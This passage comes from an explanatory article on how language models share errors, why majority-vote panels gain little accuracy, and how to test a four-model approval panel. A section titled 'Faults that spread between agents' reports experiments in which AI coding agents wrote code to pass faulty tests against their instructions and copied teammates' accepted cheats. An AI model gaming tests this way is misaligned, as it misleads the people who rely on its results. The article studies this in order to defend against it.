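| Majority vote wrong | 10 | 30 |

Panel B's vote is wrong three times as often as panel A's, and more often than any of its members. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses an identity that explains the difference. If D is the average share of questions that a pair gets wrong together, and F is the share that all three get wrong, then the majority is wrong on

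3D − 2F

of the questions. A question that defeats all three models counts once for each of the three pairs, so it has to be subtracted twice. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the general result: with three or more models, no statistic computed from pairs can fix how often all of them fail.

With only two models the correlation is enough. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both are wrong as

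p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and r is the correlation between the errors. Models that are wrong 10% and 5% of the time would both be wrong on 0.5% of inputs if they failed independently. With an r of 0.3 the figure is 2.5%, and it can't exceed 5%, the error rate of the better model.

### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of shared errors, covering more than 350 models. It uses multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace. On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%.

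Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models also did, even when their companies and architectures differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. An operator who picks models from different companies could therefore still end up with near-copies.

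Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The 60% figure also covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it has to be combined with a measurement of how often that happens.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

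The models' average accuracy was about 75%. Fifteen independent models with that accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time, so shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy by roughly 14 points. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received or to a ruling made after their training, and one question contained a mistake, so not all of these errors were misconceptions about law. Anyone who tests a panel should read the questions that most of its models get wrong before blaming the models.

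The excess of shared errors is clearest on items that every model gets wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Individual error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by the effective-number formula the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

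Kohli's items were unusually open to dispute, since the answer counted as correct was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose. Some of the nine-way errors may be defensible readings. Chen used mathematics problems, which leave less room for dispute. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. No voting rule could have been right on more than 94.8%, because a vote can only select an answer that some model gave.

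How often models fail together depends heavily on the format of the questions. In a set of 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly when it was multiple-choice. Chen asked the same questions without the options, and every model failed on the same ten. With many models and four options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. Operators should therefore test a panel of models in the format it will be used in, and not rely on its multiple-choice scores.

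Shared errors are also hard to spot in use. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that when groups of three models answered medical questions, many of the high-risk errors were unanimous. A doctor who reviewed only the cases on which the models disagreed would have missed them.

### Why copies of one model add little

Running the same model several times is cheaper than buying access to several models, but the copies barely count as separate nodes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this with Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models, grouping copies of the same model into teams of two to 30.

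They split the error of each answer, measured in powers of ten, into three parts:

error = μ + c + u.

Here μ is the model's overall bias, c is its additional bias on that question, and u varies from one attempt to the next. Averaging the team's answers reduces only u. Variation in c from question to question made up a median of 91% of the variance, so using a team of 30 copies instead of one reduced error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies had been unbiased on every question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

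Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared part of the error unchanged. Anyone who took the narrower range as a sign of accuracy would have been badly misled. The models were small, with at most 72 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to the strongest models.

Ding (2026) found something similar in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* with GPT-4.1, a larger but now dated model. GPT-4.1 answered each science question 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

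### Does diversity help?

Using models from different families lowers the correlation between their errors, but does not always reduce the number of errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models from five families to judge whether claims were true, and used two kinds of simple classifier to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one kind, the correlation fell from 0.36 for pairs within a family to 0.26 for pairs across families, and the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

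The effect is so small because, in the formula for two models, diversity lowers r, but about half of the shared error came from p₁p₂, which depends only on how accurate the models are. A partner from another family may also be less accurate, which can cancel the benefit. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than checking who made the models.

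Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, estimate how much diversity could achieve in a large panel. They use a Gaussian copula, a way of joining separate error rates into one joint distribution. Each model gets a hidden score on each question, made up partly of a difficulty common to all the models and partly of its own random noise. A model is wrong when its score falls below a threshold. If every model has accuracy α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, then even the best possible rule for combining an unlimited number of models is wrong at a rate of

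Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 80% accurate, the formula gives 17% when ρ is 0.75 and 10% when it is 0.45. Those values are typical of what Turkmen and colleagues measured on medical questions within and across families.

The actual gain was much smaller. The best single model was wrong about 17% of the time. The five most accurate models together were wrong 17.0% of the time, and five models chosen for the information they added were wrong 16.3% of the time. Models from other families made more varied errors, but they also made more errors overall.

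The copula matched the observed pattern of joint errors among 12 models, but Chen found that it predicted less than half of the cases in which all 67 models failed. These results are compatible because the shortfall was negligible for pairs and grew with the size of the group. The copula is probably accurate enough for a small panel, but it probably underestimates how often the models in a large panel all fail together. Chen suggests that some questions cause every model to fail, much like the shared event in the beta-factor model.

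Operators may be able to choose a more varied panel without a set of test questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs. Two responses have a similar structure if they take up much less space when compressed together than separately. The researchers removed the part of the result that length and the mix of characters could explain, then used the remainder to measure how differently two models write.

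Pairs of models whose writing differed more chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, although the association was modest. Five-model panels selected for this kind of diversity gave 11.4 wrong verdicts per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels not selected this way. This improvement requires almost no extra resources, but about nine tenths of the wrong verdicts remain.

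### When voting improves accuracy

Whether voting "works" depends partly on the comparison:

| Test | Average member | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 75% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs, nine models (Kohli) | 68% | 72.0% | 71.8% |

In both tests, voting clearly beat the average member but did not beat the best one. Kim tried every trio from pools of 20 to 30 models and found that the vote beat the best member in 10% of trios on one benchmark, 5% on another and 0.6% on a third.

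*BioEVAL* (2026) reports an exception, a five-model panel that scored 92.5% on 359 bioengineering questions, compared with 90.0% for the best single model. One member of the panel was a very small model whose errors differed from the others'. However, the researchers chose the panel by its score on the same 359 questions, so they treat the gain as an upper limit.

Chen provides better evidence by comparing models with similar accuracy. Votes among three different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than votes among three answers from the best model, and they were more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that errors in mixed panels were independent enough for majority voting to work on classification tasks. Voting therefore seems most useful when the models are about equally accurate and fail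 on different questions.

Another reason to run a panel, besides accuracy, is to tolerate a compromised or faulty member. A single model that scores 90.5% offers no protection if an attacker takes it over or its developer releases a faulty update. None of these studies tested that case, so they are evidence against voting as an easy way to raise accuracy, but not against using a panel for fault tolerance.

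### Faults that spread between agents

The models discussed so far answered separately, but when AI agents can see one another's work, one agent's fault can cause the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) demonstrated this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could submit correct code anyway, report the test, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which their instructions forbade.

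When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code that showed whether each submission had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents that see each other's cheating can undo a fault bound. Suppose four agents would each cheat on 7% of problems. If they work separately, two or more cheat on 2.7% of problems. If the first cheat enters a shared record and each agent that sees it then cheats with a probability of 94%, two or more cheat on 25% of problems. At least one agent cheats on almost exactly the same share of problems, so tolerating one faulty agent (f = 1) offers practically no protection.

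In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and that even a rejected one shows them a method that passes the test. Operators would therefore be wise to mark rejected work and also keep it out of the shared record.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

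Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, all the agents in these networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore clear some faults, as scheduled repair does for servers.

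Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that no honest solution could pass, so the 94% figure is not a general rate of infection. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid notes that in another study an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

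Mixing strong and weak models may not contain the problem either. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), cheating spread from agents built on small open-weight models to stronger commercial models through shared code, memory and plans. On hard tasks, the cheating sometimes intensified after the original agent left, because later agents added more persuasive justifications to the code.

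### Assessing a four-model panel

Suppose a company wants four models to approve or refuse requests to change a live system. A trusted program collects the votes before any model sees another's answer. Three matching votes decide a request, and a two-two split goes to a person. The company tests the models on 2,000 past requests whose correct verdicts it knows. The inputs in this example are illustrative.

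| Model | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 3% |
| B | 80 | 4% |
| C | 100 | 5% |
| D | 160 | 8% |

If the models failed independently, all four would be right on 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.92, or 81.4%, of requests, and exactly one would be wrong on 17.3%. On the remaining 1.3%, two or more would be wrong and the panel would exceed its bound. Three or more would be wrong on 0.04% of requests.

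The company then counts how many models were wrong on each request:

| Models wrong | Requests expected under independence | Requests counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,628 | 1,710 |
| One | 345 | 220 |
| Two | 26 | 40 |
| Three or four | 0.8 | 30 |

The panel exceeded its bound on 70 requests (3.5%), 2.6 times the independent estimate. It reached a wrong quorum on 30 requests (1.5%), about 36 times the independent estimate for that outcome. The independent estimate therefore understated how often the panel would act on a mistake far more than it understated how often the panel would fail to reach the right verdict.

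Model A alone would have given 60 wrong verdicts. The panel gave 30 and sent another 40 requests to a person, so it halved the wrong verdicts but used four times the computing and some extra staff time. The company could use the saved answers to try other combinations of models or voting rules without running the models again. It should choose the panel using one half of the requests and score it on the other, because using the same requests for both could make the panel look better than it is, as BioEVAL's researchers warned.

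If future requests resemble the test set, these counts give 95% confidence that the panel exceeds its bound on less than 4.3% of requests and reaches a wrong quorum on less than 2.0%.

Suppose the company needs to show that wrong quorums affect less than 0.1% of requests. The 3/N rule gives 3,000 test requests at 95% confidence if none of them produces a wrong quorum. If the company is prepared to allow a few, it needs more:

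| Wrong quorums allowed | Requests for 95% confidence | Requests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 6,600 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 8,400 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 13,100 |

The company has to decide how many requests the row will contain before it starts. If it kept adding requests until the panel passed, the stated confidence would no longer be correct.

A panel with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would still probably fail the smallest test, because it has only a 22% chance of producing no wrong quorums in 3,000 requests. To give that panel about an 80% chance of passing, the company would need to run roughly 19,400 requests and allow up to 12 wrong quorums.

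Dangerous requests need their own test set because, when they are rare, errors on them barely change the overall average. If only 20 of the 2,000 requests were dangerous and the panel handled all 20 correctly, its true error rate on dangerous requests could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

Someone has to determine the right verdict for every test request, which makes large tests expensive. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't require known answers. The company could ask each model whether a request complies with the rules and, separately, whether it breaks them. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them. If two models do this on the same request, both have wrongly answered yes to the same question, so the share of such requests is a minimum for how often the two make this error together.

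On three of the datasets that Gorbett and colleagues used, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but this check could prove only 2–11% false. It misses any request that both models consistently get wrong by answering yes to the false claim and no to the true one.
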